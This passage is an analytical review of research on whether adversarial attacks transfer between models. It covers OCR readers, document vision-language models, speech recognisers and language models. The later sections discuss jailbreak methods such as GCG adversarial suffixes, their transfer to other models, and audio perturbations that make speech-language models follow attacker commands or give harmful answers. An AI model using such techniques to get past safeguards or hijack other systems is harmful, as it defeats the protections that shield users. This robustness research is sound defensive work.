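In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source reader whose current version works much like a CRNN. Using Tesseract's weights, they looked for a small change that would make it output a text t of their choice, by minimising

c · L_CTC(x′, t) + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

where L_CTC is the loss that CTC training minimises and c balances it against the size of the change. In one email about military forces, Tesseract then read "increase" as "decrease".

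Images altered to fool Tesseract did not fool other text-recognition systems. Older systems, such as GOCR, cut each line into single characters before recognising them. OCRopus uses a recurrent network, as Tesseract does, but first turns every pixel black or white, which removes almost all of the perturbation. Song and Shmatikov therefore attribute the failure to preprocessing, though they give no transfer rates. They could have tested this explanation by running OCRopus's network on the altered images without that step. Even Tesseract is no longer fooled when an altered word is pasted into another document, because its recurrent layers combine each word with its neighbours.

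Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, got a different result with Tesseract as the target. Their source model was a Chinese text reader combining DenseNet, a convolutional network, with CTC. They took 158 printed sentences and tried to change one character in each to a similar-looking one that altered the meaning. They could change each pixel by up to 0.2 of the brightness range (51 of 255 steps), either across the whole image or only inside a region such as a watermark. They then gave the same images to Tesseract.

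| Alteration | Source: chosen text | Source: any error | Tesseract: chosen text | Tesseract: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.4% | 93.7% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Inside a watermark | 60.8% | 61.4% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Inside a watermark, darkening only | 52.5% | 53.2% | 19.6% | 88.6% |
| On top of a grey watermark | 55.1% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Along the edges of letters | 87.3% | 88.0% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
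| Plain grey watermark, no attack | Not reported | 37.9% | Not reported | 17.1% |

Chen and Xu suggest that the perturbations cause errors in Tesseract either because they disturb features that both models use or because Tesseract can't handle noise. Their figures suggest that noise explains a good part of the errors. The basic watermark attack caused errors on 139 sentences in Tesseract but only 97 in the model it was computed for, so at least 42 images caused errors in Tesseract but not in the source model. Song and Shmatikov also found that Tesseract rejects more images as the perturbation grows. The plain watermark is a poor control for noise because it is an even grey. Random noise of the same strength in the same region would have been better.

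Noise is a less likely explanation when Tesseract outputs the attacker's chosen text, because noise should rarely produce one particular wrong character. But four of the five attacks produced the chosen text in Tesseract on 30 or 31 sentences, although their success on the source model ranged from 52.5% to 92.4%. Perhaps Tesseract confuses those pairs of similar characters under almost any disturbance. Counting how often it outputs the chosen text with random noise, or with no alteration, would settle this.

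### What preprocessing removes

Binarisation, the conversion to black and white, erases some changes and amplifies others. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the threshold is 0.5. Darkening a background pixel from 0.95 to 0.75 has no effect, because both values become white. Darkening a pixel on the edge of a letter from 0.55 to 0.45 turns it from white to black, so a change of 0.1 becomes a change of 1. An attack concentrated on edges could therefore survive binarisation, while an attack spread over the background would have nearly all its changes removed.

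Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, and two text-reading systems may average over very different areas. For example, TrOCR resizes a scanned line of 1,536 × 96 pixels to 384 × 384, so each of its pixels covers four scan pixels in width but only a quarter of one in height. A CRNN that scales the same line to a height of 32 receives 512 × 32 pixels, each covering 3 × 3 scan pixels. One CRNN pixel therefore spans 12 rows of TrOCR's image. If a perturbation computed on TrOCR's image changed sign independently from row to row, averaging over 12 rows would leave about 1/√12, or 29%, of its strength, while a broader pattern would lose less.

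Chen and Xu measured the effect of several such steps on their source model. Strong JPEG compression cut the rate at which the model output the attacker's chosen text from 92.4% to 38.6% when the attack covered the whole image, and from 60.8% to 46.2% when it stayed inside the watermark. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut that rate to 2.5% or less for every attack. But at least 95.6% of the filtered images still gave some error, because the filter blurred the text. Preprocessing can therefore prevent the model from outputting the chosen text but still leave many errors, a pattern also seen in the Tesseract results.

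An attacker who knows the preprocessing can account for it. Song and Shmatikov optimised an attack on one word over several scales, then printed and scanned the result, and Tesseract still read "Superiority" as "inferiority". The change to the image was about five times as large as in a comparable digital attack and visibly noisier. Preprocessing therefore protects best against attackers who don't know what it does.

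### Rerunning an attack on different readers

Method transfer between text readers is common. In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (2020), Xu and colleagues attacked five models that read text in photographs. Three used CTC, including the CRNN, and two used an attention decoder that outputs one character at a time. Targeted and untargeted attacks worked on all five, but they adapted the loss to each kind of decoder and used each model's own weights. They also submitted altered images to Baidu OCR, a commercial system, and report that these corrupted its output too. This is example transfer, though the question about noise in the Tesseract results applies here too.

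*When Vision Fails* (2023) describes an attack that doesn't need access to a model's weights. Boucher and colleagues added up to five diacritics, such as accents and dots, to a sentence before rendering it as an image. A genetic algorithm chose the marks by querying the system and keeping those that most degraded its output. With five marks, TrOCR's output differed from the correct sentence by 12 edits on average, compared with almost none without them. Between 93% and 98% of 194 respondents still retyped the example sentences correctly.

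The attack also worked when the researchers reran it on other systems:

| System | Measure | Clean | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR followed by a translation model | Translation score | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Translation model that reads rendered text | Translation score | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| TrOCR followed by a filter for abusive language | Correct decisions | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| CANINE, a language model, answering questions | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

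CANINE's score fell the most, although it reads character codes and receives no image, so the similar falls in the first two rows may not come from a weakness in how transformers process images. Text with misplaced diacritics is probably just unusual for all these models. Boucher and colleagues computed new marks for each system, so the results do not show whether one marked sentence would cause errors in several. That would be easy to test by rendering the sentence and submitting it to another system.

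More recent document models answer questions about a page directly from its image. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, Pix2Struct and Donut, on 1,000 invoices. They made Pix2Struct give a chosen answer to one question nearly every time, using 20 steps of PGD and changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. Donut required 100 steps, a limit on colour changes four times as large and a different loss, and the attack succeeded on slightly less than 80% of pages. This loss was almost the same as the Carlini-Wagner penalty that Beerens and Higham used on TrOCR.

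The gap widened when the attack could change only a small square in a corner of the page. The success rate stayed close to 100% on Pix2Struct but was below 20% on Donut. The rate on Donut fell almost to zero when the attacker wanted two chosen answers at once. Both models are transformers that read a page without a separate OCR step, yet they were not equally easy to attack.

Pintore and colleagues did not test whether attack images made for Pix2Struct also worked on Donut, or the reverse. Differences in preprocessing would make transfer difficult. Pix2Struct writes the question across the top of the page image and keeps the page's proportions when it rescales. Donut takes the question as text and fits the page onto a fixed canvas with padding, so the same square on the page would fall on different patches in the two models. The attacks usually left the answers to other questions about the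 same page unchanged, so they probably exploited details that another model may not share. They survived being saved as ordinary image files because the researchers rounded the pixel values to whole steps throughout the optimisation.

### Damage that needs no optimisation

An altered page can fool several text-reading systems without exploiting any weakness specific to neural networks. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, tried to make school assignments hard for software to read. They spaced the letters and words further apart, varied the darkness of individual letters and laid diagonal stripes over the page. They gave the same altered pages to EasyOCR, Tesseract and the transformer GOT-OCR2, and did not use any of these systems to compute the changes.

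| Reader | CER on assignments, clean and altered | CER on reading passages, clean and altered |
|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 6.9% and 55.9% | 7.3% and 81.1% |
| Tesseract | 2.3% and 100% | 1.0% and 38.8% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% and 48.1% | 0.8% and 90.4% |

The transformer seemed the most robust of the three on the nine assignments and the least robust on the reading passages, so comparing architectures on a single set of documents can mislead. Four readability experts considered diagonal stripes unreadable, so people would have struggled with them too, and the pages were therefore not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

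Salaun and colleagues also ran attacks that query the reader and use only the text it returns. The strongest had little effect when it could change each pixel by up to 32/255. At 64/255, it raised the character error rate on the attacked lines to about 50% for EasyOCR and Tesseract and 58% for GOT-OCR2. The similar results show that the method transfers between readers, but the researchers report no test of whether a line altered for one reader also fools another.

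Comparing attacks with a random baseline can change the conclusion of a transfer test, as one study of document models shows. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, studied six families of models that extract information from forms and receipts. The models rely on an OCR program to read the page and supply the words, with a box around each word or line. Some of the models also receive the page image.

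The attack moved the boxes and the pixels inside them and replaced 10% of the characters. Each moved box had to overlap the original by at least 0.6, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box shifted sideways by a quarter of its width just meets this limit, since 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. Nguyen Tien and Le either moved the boxes at random or used PGD on one model, LayoutLMv3, to find the most harmful positions. The table shows by how many points each model's F1 score fell on a set of scanned forms.

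| Model | Random positions | Positions computed on LayoutLMv3 |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (source) | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 40.8 | 55.5 |
| ERNIE-Layout | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| LayTextLLM | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 mini | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The attack reduced LayoutLMv2's score by 55.5 points, but random positions alone reduced it by 40.8. Transfer accounts for at most about 15 points of the loss, and for about 2 points in the other three targets. LayoutLMv2 also lost nearly twice as much as the source model, which suggests that it is fragile in general. Nguyen Tien and Le call the transfer strong even for models without visual input, but on these forms the computed positions were only slightly more effective against such models than random ones. The largest difference they report for such a model is 5.5 points, on receipts. These models receive the altered words and boxes directly, so the experiment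 provides little evidence about attacks on pixels.

### Adversarial watermarks on current models

*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of transfer between current document models. Its attack, WASP, prints the word "confidential" repeatedly across a page in faint grey, then changes only the pixels inside those letters. The watermark covers about 8% of the page, and each pixel in it can change by up to half the brightness range, so the attack is visible but looks like a normal part of a document. Volunteers judged all the original text readable on about 98% of pages, whether the watermark was ordinary or adversarial.

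WASP does not aim at a particular wrong answer. It tries to make the vectors that leave the connector as different as possible from those of the clean page. For vision token i, with clean vector zᵢ and attacked vector zᵢ′, the penalty is

ℓᵢ = max( 0, cos(zᵢ, zᵢ′) )

The attack divides the page into R regions, averages the penalties in each to get s₁ to s_R, and minimises

(1/β) · log( (1/R) · Σ over r of exp(β · s_r) ), with β = 10

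This formula gives the most weight to the regions that have changed least. If one region has a remaining similarity of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first gets more than 99.9% of the weight. A plain average would weight them equally and could leave one paragraph readable while the rest of the page was scrambled.

Han and colleagues tested the adversarial watermarks on two vision-language models with 5,349 questions about scanned documents. Of the questions each model answered correctly on clean pages, the adversarial watermarks caused wrong answers to 96.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 71.9% for InternVL2.5. An ordinary watermark caused wrong answers to 4.0% and 8.9%, and random changes of the same strength inside the letters to 5.2% and 8.3%, so noise and covered text explain very little of the damage.

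For the transfer test, they reused the finished pages on other models without any further changes. The test covered 200 pages and 894 questions.

| Source and target | Ordinary watermark | Transferred attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Mistral to LLaVA with Vicuna | 24.2% | 66.3% | 42.1 |
| InternVL 8B to InternVL 2B | 12.1% | 50.1% | 38.0 |
| Qwen 7B to Qwen 3B | 6.1% | 17.1% | 11.0 |
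| InternVL 8B to Qwen 7B | 5.2% | 11.4% | 6.2 |
| Qwen 7B to InternVL 8B | 9.5% | 12.3% | 2.8 |

The attack often did far more damage than an ordinary watermark when it transferred between models of the same family, but it added only a few points between families. The transfer test had no random-noise control, but random changes did so little on Qwen and InternVL that noise is unlikely to explain a gain of 38 points. Noise is harder to rule out for the LLaVA model, which already failed on a quarter of the questions with an ordinary watermark.

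### Weights, design or preprocessing?

Transfer within families would be unsurprising if both models in a pair contained the same trained encoder. The supplement to *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* rules this out for two of the three pairs. Within both the InternVL and Qwen pairs, the vision encoders have the same design but different weights, and the connectors have different shapes. Han's group does not state whether the two LLaVA models share vision weights. Both are based on CLIP, a publicly released encoder trained to match images with captions, so their vision weights are probably identical or very close. If so, the pair with the largest gain also has the most similar vision weights.

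Although the two InternVL encoders have different weights, both may have started from one pretrained model and kept similar internal representations, like the fine-tuned Llama models that Gupta and colleagues tested. The gain of 38 points between the InternVL models is therefore good evidence that weights need not be identical for attacks to transfer, but only weak evidence that a common design is enough.

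The two Qwen models also share an encoder design, yet the gain was only 11 points, which suggests that design alone does not determine transfer. Transfer preserved roughly 12% of the damage WASP did to the larger Qwen model, compared with about 60% for InternVL, so a weak attack on the source does not explain the small gain.

Resizing may be one reason. Han and colleagues shrank 96 attacked pages and gave them back to the model they had used to compute the attack. The table shows the attack success rate for each limit on the length of the page's longer side.

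| Longest side | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| 1,920 pixels | 25.3% | 67.4% |
| 1,600 pixels | 19.6% | 62.9% |
| 1,280 pixels | 16.6% | 48.9% |

Resizing reduced the success rate on Qwen to between 17% and 25%, even with the model's weights unchanged. Ordinary watermarks accounted for 6% to 9% at those sizes. Qwen processes pages close to their original resolution, and each vision token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so resizing moves the watermark's letters relative to the grid. InternVL fits every page into a limited number of 448-pixel tiles, so it rescales large pages anyway. The Qwen watermarks seem to have depended on exact pixel positions. A perturbation that fails on its own source model after a small resize is unlikely to work on a model with different weights. The InternVL watermarks survived resizing better and also transferred better, but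 two model families are too few to establish a rule.

Han's group made the attack less dependent on image size by optimising the watermarks over several sizes at once. The success rate on Qwen at 1,920 pixels rose from 25.3% to 40.9%, while at the original size it fell from 97.6% to 86.0%. The group did not test these watermarks on other models. If the new watermarks transferred much better to the smaller Qwen, the low figure in the transfer test would be due more to an overly specific attack than to a lack of shared weaknesses.

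Another experiment keeps the weights fixed and changes both the input and the task. MinerU2.5 converts whole pages to structured text. It uses one model twice, first to find the blocks of text on a shrunken page and then to read each block from a crop. The researchers computed watermarks to disrupt the first step. The error in the extracted text, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.06 to 0.84. When they supplied the layout from the clean page, the error on the attacked page was only 0.07. When they combined the clean page with the layout from the attacked one, the error was 0.84. The watermark therefore disrupted the search for text but barely affected the reading, even though the same network did both.

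TrOCR receives lines of text that another program has already cut out. Some of the most damaging attacks on document readers may therefore never affect the step that TrOCR performs, which matters when comparing them with TrOCR.

Differences in design may still partly explain why attacks transfer poorly between model families. When Han and colleagues placed the watermark mostly on blank parts of the page and recomputed it, it spoiled 99.1% of answers on Qwen but only 21.6% on InternVL. Near the text, it spoiled 96.6% on Qwen and 64.1% on InternVL. They suggest that Qwen's encoder can carry a disturbance from the margin to distant text, whereas InternVL encodes its tiles separately. An attack that relies on long-distance effects in Qwen would therefore be much less effective on InternVL. However, the two models also differ in weights, training data and preprocessing, so the small gains from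 transferring attacks between families cannot be attributed to any one difference.

### No test from TrOCR to another reader

Beerens and Higham attacked TrOCR by altering pixels, and Boucher and colleagues attacked it with diacritics. Neither group tested its altered images on another text-reading system. The experiments that tested attacks across systems used others, such as Tesseract, LayoutLMv3 and InternVL. So none of these studies shows whether an image that fools TrOCR would also fool a CRNN, Donut or a vision-language model.

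The nearest evidence on handwriting comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026), which uses pen movements instead of images. The paper attacked a convolutional network that recognises single characters from the path of the pen, then tested the altered characters on another convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer. Standard attacks such as PGD worked well on the source network but transferred poorly.

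Tamura and colleagues' own method, which adds no noise to the coordinates, transferred better. At each step, it deletes the point on the path that most supports the correct answer and inserts a new one, halfway between two neighbours, where the path matters least. This preserves the character's shape but changes how the points are spread along it. They thus found, as others have with images, that fine noise tends to be specific to one model. But their method has no direct equivalent for a scanned line of text, and none of their models had to transcribe a whole text.

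If TrOCR behaves like the document models, perturbations made to attack it may fail even on the Hungarian text-recognition model that also uses DeiT, unless both models resize the text-line image in much the same way. Transfer to a CRNN is even less likely because it resizes the image very differently.

A useful experiment would test each altered line of text on the second system twice, once as an ordinary image file and once with the difference in resizing corrected as far as possible. Random noise of the same size would be the control in both tests. If the attack caused more errors than the noise only after the correction, preprocessing would be the main barrier to transfer. If it caused no more errors than the noise in either test, the two systems would probably not share the weakness it exploits.

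## Do attacks cross between speech recognisers and between language models?

Like TrOCR, a speech recogniser converts a continuous signal into text, and many recognisers use the same encoder-decoder design. Transfer is also easier to test with speech, because different models can usually take the same waveform without a step like resizing a page image. Early experiments found that attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence did not transfer between recognisers at all. Later experiments found substantial transfer, but only between models with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings before it learns to transcribe.

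### Separately trained copies

A copy with the target's design and training data should be a nearly ideal source model. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested this in *SoK* with DeepSpeech, a recurrent recogniser that uses CTC. They trained nine copies on LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. They then used a Carlini-Wagner attack to alter 98 recordings that every copy had transcribed correctly, until one copy output a chosen sentence, such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 altered recordings produced the chosen sentence in another copy. None of the 239,968 recordings altered with PGD transferred either.

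Giving the copies the same seed made no difference. The researchers attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so identical settings still produce different weights.

Only the exact sentence counted as a success, so the tests did not measure whether the recordings caused other errors. Attacks with easier targets sometimes transferred. When the researchers aimed for the source model's second most likely transcription, 6.5% of the faintly altered recordings and 40% of the more strongly altered ones worked on other copies. For the third most likely transcription, the rates were 3% and 31%. The copies therefore shared some weaknesses, but too few for an attack to transfer when its target was far from the original text.

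Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause in much smaller recognisers, with about 250,000 parameters, that identify a spoken digit from one to nine. They trained five copies of each version with identical settings and set no fixed perturbation budget. The table shows how often a recording that produced a chosen output in one copy also produced it in another.

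| Change to the recogniser or task | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers instead of fixed acoustic features | 60% |
| Convolution instead of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a string of characters | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four spoken digits instead of one | 4% |

Length alone can explain the last row. If each digit transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four transfer 0.42⁴ = 3% of the time. But it can't explain why nothing transferred to DeepSpeech. At the 19% rate for 30 words, a three-word target such as "open the door" would transfer 0.19³ = 0.7% of the time, or in about 15 of the 2,253 recordings made for that sentence. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to DeepSpeech's size and complexity. Removing or changing its components one at a time never raised the rate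 above zero.

Replacing the recurrent layer doubled the transfer rate between copies, so a model's design affects how similar its separately trained copies are. But attacks still did not transfer between full-sized models that shared a design. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests another reason: the altered recordings were fitted too closely to one DeepSpeech model. On this view, how robust the perturbation is matters more than how similar the models are.

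### What pretraining changes

Targeted attacks did transfer between newer recognisers. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, studied wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and related models, which pass the waveform through convolutional layers and a transformer and output characters with CTC. They computed each perturbation on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT together and kept the version that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec. On average, the speech had 1,000 times the energy of the perturbation. The target for each of the 85 recordings was an unrelated sentence of similar length.

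They measured success as 1 minus the word error rate against the chosen sentence. The word error rate is the CER with words in place of characters. A success rate of 50% therefore means that roughly half the words came out as planned, not that half the recordings produced the whole sentence. This measure is more lenient than the one in *SoK*. The last column of the table gives the word error rate against the words actually spoken, capped at 100%.

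| Pretraining of the target model | Models | Chosen words | Errors in the real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech or Libri-Light, like the source models | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Common Voice, or Libri-Light mixed with other collections | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

Design made little difference among the models without self-supervised pretraining. A model that combines convolutional and recurrent layers produced 5.9% of the chosen words, and a transformer trained on the same recordings produced 6.5%. Untargeted damage depended much less on pretraining, as the last column shows, although noise may account for some of that damage.

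Olivier and colleagues then kept the model design fixed and varied only the pretraining. They compared wav2vec 2.0 models in two sizes, all trained to transcribe the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Some were first pretrained on the same recordings without transcripts, and the others had no pretraining. This time they counted matching characters. Rates up to about 20% mean little on this measure, because two random sentences already match that much.

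| Source | Target | Chosen characters |
|---|---|---|
| Large, pretrained | Base, pretrained | 47.1% |
| Base, pretrained | Large, pretrained | 44.6% |
| Large, pretrained | Large, not pretrained | 11.2% |
| Large, not pretrained | Large, pretrained | 2.5% |
| Large, not pretrained | Base, not pretrained | 19.1% |
| Base, not pretrained | Large, not pretrained | 22.9% |

Without pretraining, models showed little more than chance agreement even when they shared a design and training data. With pretraining, attacks transferred between models of two different sizes, which cannot contain the same weights, and between models with different pretraining tasks. Perturbations computed on HuBERT alone produced 56% to 84% of the attacker's chosen characters on six wav2vec 2.0, Data2Vec and larger HuBERT models.

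The models without pretraining were less accurate, with word error rates of 9% to 11%, but their lower accuracy does not explain why they resisted the attacks. A pretrained model that had learned to transcribe from only 10 hours of speech was about as inaccurate, yet it output 43% of the chosen characters when given attacks built on the large pretrained model. Low accuracy may partly explain why the models without pretraining were poor sources of attacks, because the 10-hour model was a poor source too.

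Attacks can transfer between models that share pretrained weights even when similar pretraining alone is not enough. Olivier and colleagues trained a pretrained base model to transcribe using only one hour of speech, then used it as the source of an attack. The perturbations produced 53% and 73% of the chosen characters on two models that had started from the same pretrained weights, but only 8% and 3% on the two larger models, which had similar pretraining.

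The attack also had to avoid fitting the source model too closely, as *A Modularized Approach* predicted. Olivier and colleagues computed the perturbations with dropout, a training technique that disables random units, switched on. Without it, the attacks converged faster on the source model but stopped transferring. Dropout did not help on models without pretraining, so a more robust perturbation was necessary for transfer but not sufficient.

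Olivier and colleagues explain the role of pretraining with the idea of shared fragile features. Speech contains far more information than a model needs to transcribe it, so two models trained only to transcribe may rely on different parts of it. A model pretrained to predict hidden sections of a recording must learn nearly everything in it, so two such models should have more features in common. An attack with a long target sentence depends on many features at once, and most of them must match for it to transfer. In a test with five small recognisers, an attack that only had to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript transferred 18% of the time. The researchers did not directly measure how much the models' features overlap.

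If this explanation holds for images too, the larger versions of TrOCR should share more weaknesses with other models than the smallest version does, because their BEiT encoders also learned by filling in hidden parts of the input.

### Whisper and speech-language models

Many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser and keep the result private. *SoK* had suggested that such models might be an exception to the lack of transfer, because fine-tuning may change a model little. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for untargeted attacks. They used four public recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, and copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations computed on the public models raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned ones from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the speech had at least 500 times the energy of the perturbation.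 The attacks were often nearly as strong as white-box attacks and still transferred after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

Attacks computed on one model work less well on models from another family. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to disturb the next three seconds of live speech before they are spoken. It raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0, the model they trained it on, from 2% to 35.6%. It raised HuBERT's to as much as 19% but did not transfer to the small version of Whisper. HuBERT has almost the same design as wav2vec 2.0 and similar pretraining, whereas Whisper learned from transcribed recordings and generates text token by token, so these results do not identify a single cause.

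A different kind of perturbation can cross between these families. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes the features that a self-supervised speech model extracts from a recording and turns them back into sound. Recordings made to fool the small Whisper raised the large one's word error rate to 53%. The sounds in *Muting Whisper*, by contrast, never silenced a different size of Whisper. The recordings from *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also disrupted wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, on which most competing attacks failed. The authors conclude that different architectures share weaknesses. But the altered features came from a self-supervised model, which could explain why the attack affected other self-supervised models.

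Speech-language models, which answer spoken questions or instructions, often contain an encoder from an existing recogniser. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a single perturbation that makes one of them, Qwen2-Audio, follow a command chosen by the attacker. The attack targets only the model's encoder, which comes from Whisper. The paper reports transfer to new speakers, accents and collections of recordings, but all of these tests use Qwen2-Audio. Playing the perturbed recordings to another model with the same Whisper encoder would test example transfer.

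*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) provides evidence that an attack method can transfer between models. Its attack hides a perturbation in harmless audio to obtain harmful answers, and it worked on Phi-4-Multimodal and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni when the perturbation was computed separately for each model. Preprocessing could make the recordings themselves hard to transfer. After resampling to 8 kHz, which removes the higher frequencies, their attack success rate was between 13% and 43.5%, even on the models they were made for.

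### Changing characters

An attack on text has to replace, insert or delete whole characters or tokens, so it cannot add a faint perturbation. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the Charmer attack, which queries a model to find the positions where an edit would raise its loss the most. It tries every available character at those positions, keeps the most damaging edit and repeats until the model gives a wrong answer.

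On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, Charmer succeeded on 98.5% of the articles tried against BERT and 96.9% against RoBERTa, with fewer than four edits on average. It also succeeded more than 95% of the time against Llama 2 and Vicuna, which generate text. The method works on very different language models, but the edits were chosen separately for each model.

Differences in tokenisation hinder the transfer of adversarial text between models, much as resizing hinders the transfer of adversarial images. BERT and RoBERTa divide text into tokens differently, so one misspelling can give them quite different sequences. An edit that exploits an unusual split in one model may produce an ordinary split in the other.

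### The dispute over universal suffixes

Many jailbreaks add a string to the end of a harmful request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose this suffix one token at a time. They reported that suffixes computed on open models also worked on commercial ones. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed how general this transfer is. Angell and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models trained on human preferences between answers.

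Newer tests suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of target model and requests. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) computed GCG suffixes on 20 models, using 100 requests per model, and tested them on other models. Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 36% of the transferred attacks. With five source models and requests from a different benchmark, the rate was 11.8% for Mistral and averaged 5.3% across five target models.

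### Shared nearest neighbours

To measure nearest-neighbour similarity, Angell and colleagues gave their 20 models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's vector for the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest vectors. If G_A and G_B are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in models A and B, the similarity is

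similarity = (pairs in both G_A and G_B) / (pairs in either)

If the models share an average of s neighbours out of 100, the similarity equals s / (200 − s). Sharing 50 gives 0.33. By chance, they would share about one neighbour, giving a similarity of 0.005.

The researchers applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Every model answered each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful they were. A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model. A prompt counted as a success on the target model if at least one answer scored 0.5 or higher.

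The researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. They used the probability that a randomly chosen successful prompt had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 means no better than chance. Prediction was always good when the two models were highly similar, but varied widely when they were dissimilar. The relationship between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

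This measure differs from a transfer rate because it can be high even if few prompts succeed on the target, as long as those few were also the strongest on the source. Most of the prompts came from fixed strategies rather than an attack computed on the source model, so the result mainly shows that similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same known tricks.

The result also depends on whether the models belong to the same family. Several of the 20 models are successive releases of one model, such as Gemma and Gemma 1.1, and probably share much of their pretraining or even their weights. Wertheizer and colleagues therefore analysed pairs within and between families separately, using CKA on harmful prompts to measure similarity. The rank correlation between similarity and the success of transferred suffixes was 0.91 within families and −0.34 between them, so more similar models from different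 families were slightly less vulnerable to each other's attacks. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Similarity may matter less between families because some targets, such as Mistral, have weak safeguards and are vulnerable to suffixes from any source model. The two studies also used different attacks and similarity measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

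### Making models more or less alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer or only correlates with it, Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate models from other families. In one case, they trained Qwen-2.5 14B on Gemma-2 27B's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with examples of Qwen's own refusals. The similarity between the two rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they shared about 59 of 100 neighbours instead of 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, existing jailbreaks and GCG suffixes computed on the imitator both transferred better to the model it imitated.

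This is better evidence than the correlation, but imitation may have increased transfer in other ways. The imitators learned to write the same kind of answers as the originals, which could help an attacker who optimises a prompt towards a particular answer. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer kept improving. Similarity was measured on instructions that were also used for training, so it may have risen less on unfamiliar prompts. Training each model to imitate an unrelated third model would show how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning in general.

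Wertheizer and colleagues did the opposite, training five models to represent harmful prompts differently from another, fixed model. At most 1.1% of transferred attacks then succeeded. But the training also pushed the representations towards refusal and often weakened attacks computed on the retrained models, so better refusals could explain some of the protection. When they trained only for dissimilarity and did so strongly enough for full protection, the models' answers to harmless prompts also got worse.

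### Does pretraining or architecture predict transfer better?

In speech recognition, shared pretraining predicts transfer better than shared architecture does. Targeted attacks did not transfer between separately trained copies of DeepSpeech, which had the same architecture, and attacks did little better than chance with wav2vec 2.0 models that had no pretraining. Attacks transferred well between models with different pretraining tasks and sizes if the models had learned from similar recordings. The strongest evidence that architecture matters comes from speaker recognition, where the output is a single identity. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) reports that every attack transferred between systems of the same design that differed in one setting, while fewer transferred between different designs.

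The results for language models support the same conclusion, but less clearly. All 20 models in Angell and colleagues' study were the same general type of transformer, so architecture can explain little of the variation in transfer between pairs. Model family was more informative, but models in a family may share pretraining data, a tokenizer and sometimes weights, and none of these experiments separates their effects.

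The self-supervised speech models that shared weaknesses all had nearly the same architecture. Pretraining made attacks transfer between these models, but it may not do so between a transformer and a recurrent network. An experimenter could test this by pretraining both on the same unlabelled recordings and checking whether attacks made on each one also fool the other.

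## Do attacks cross between vision-language models?

Results on transfer between vision-language models seem to conflict. Images optimised to make one model comply with harmful requests have mostly failed on other models. But images optimised on public encoders to resemble a different scene make most leading commercial models describe that scene. Neither kind of attack queries the target model while preparing the image.

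### Jailbreak images that work on one model

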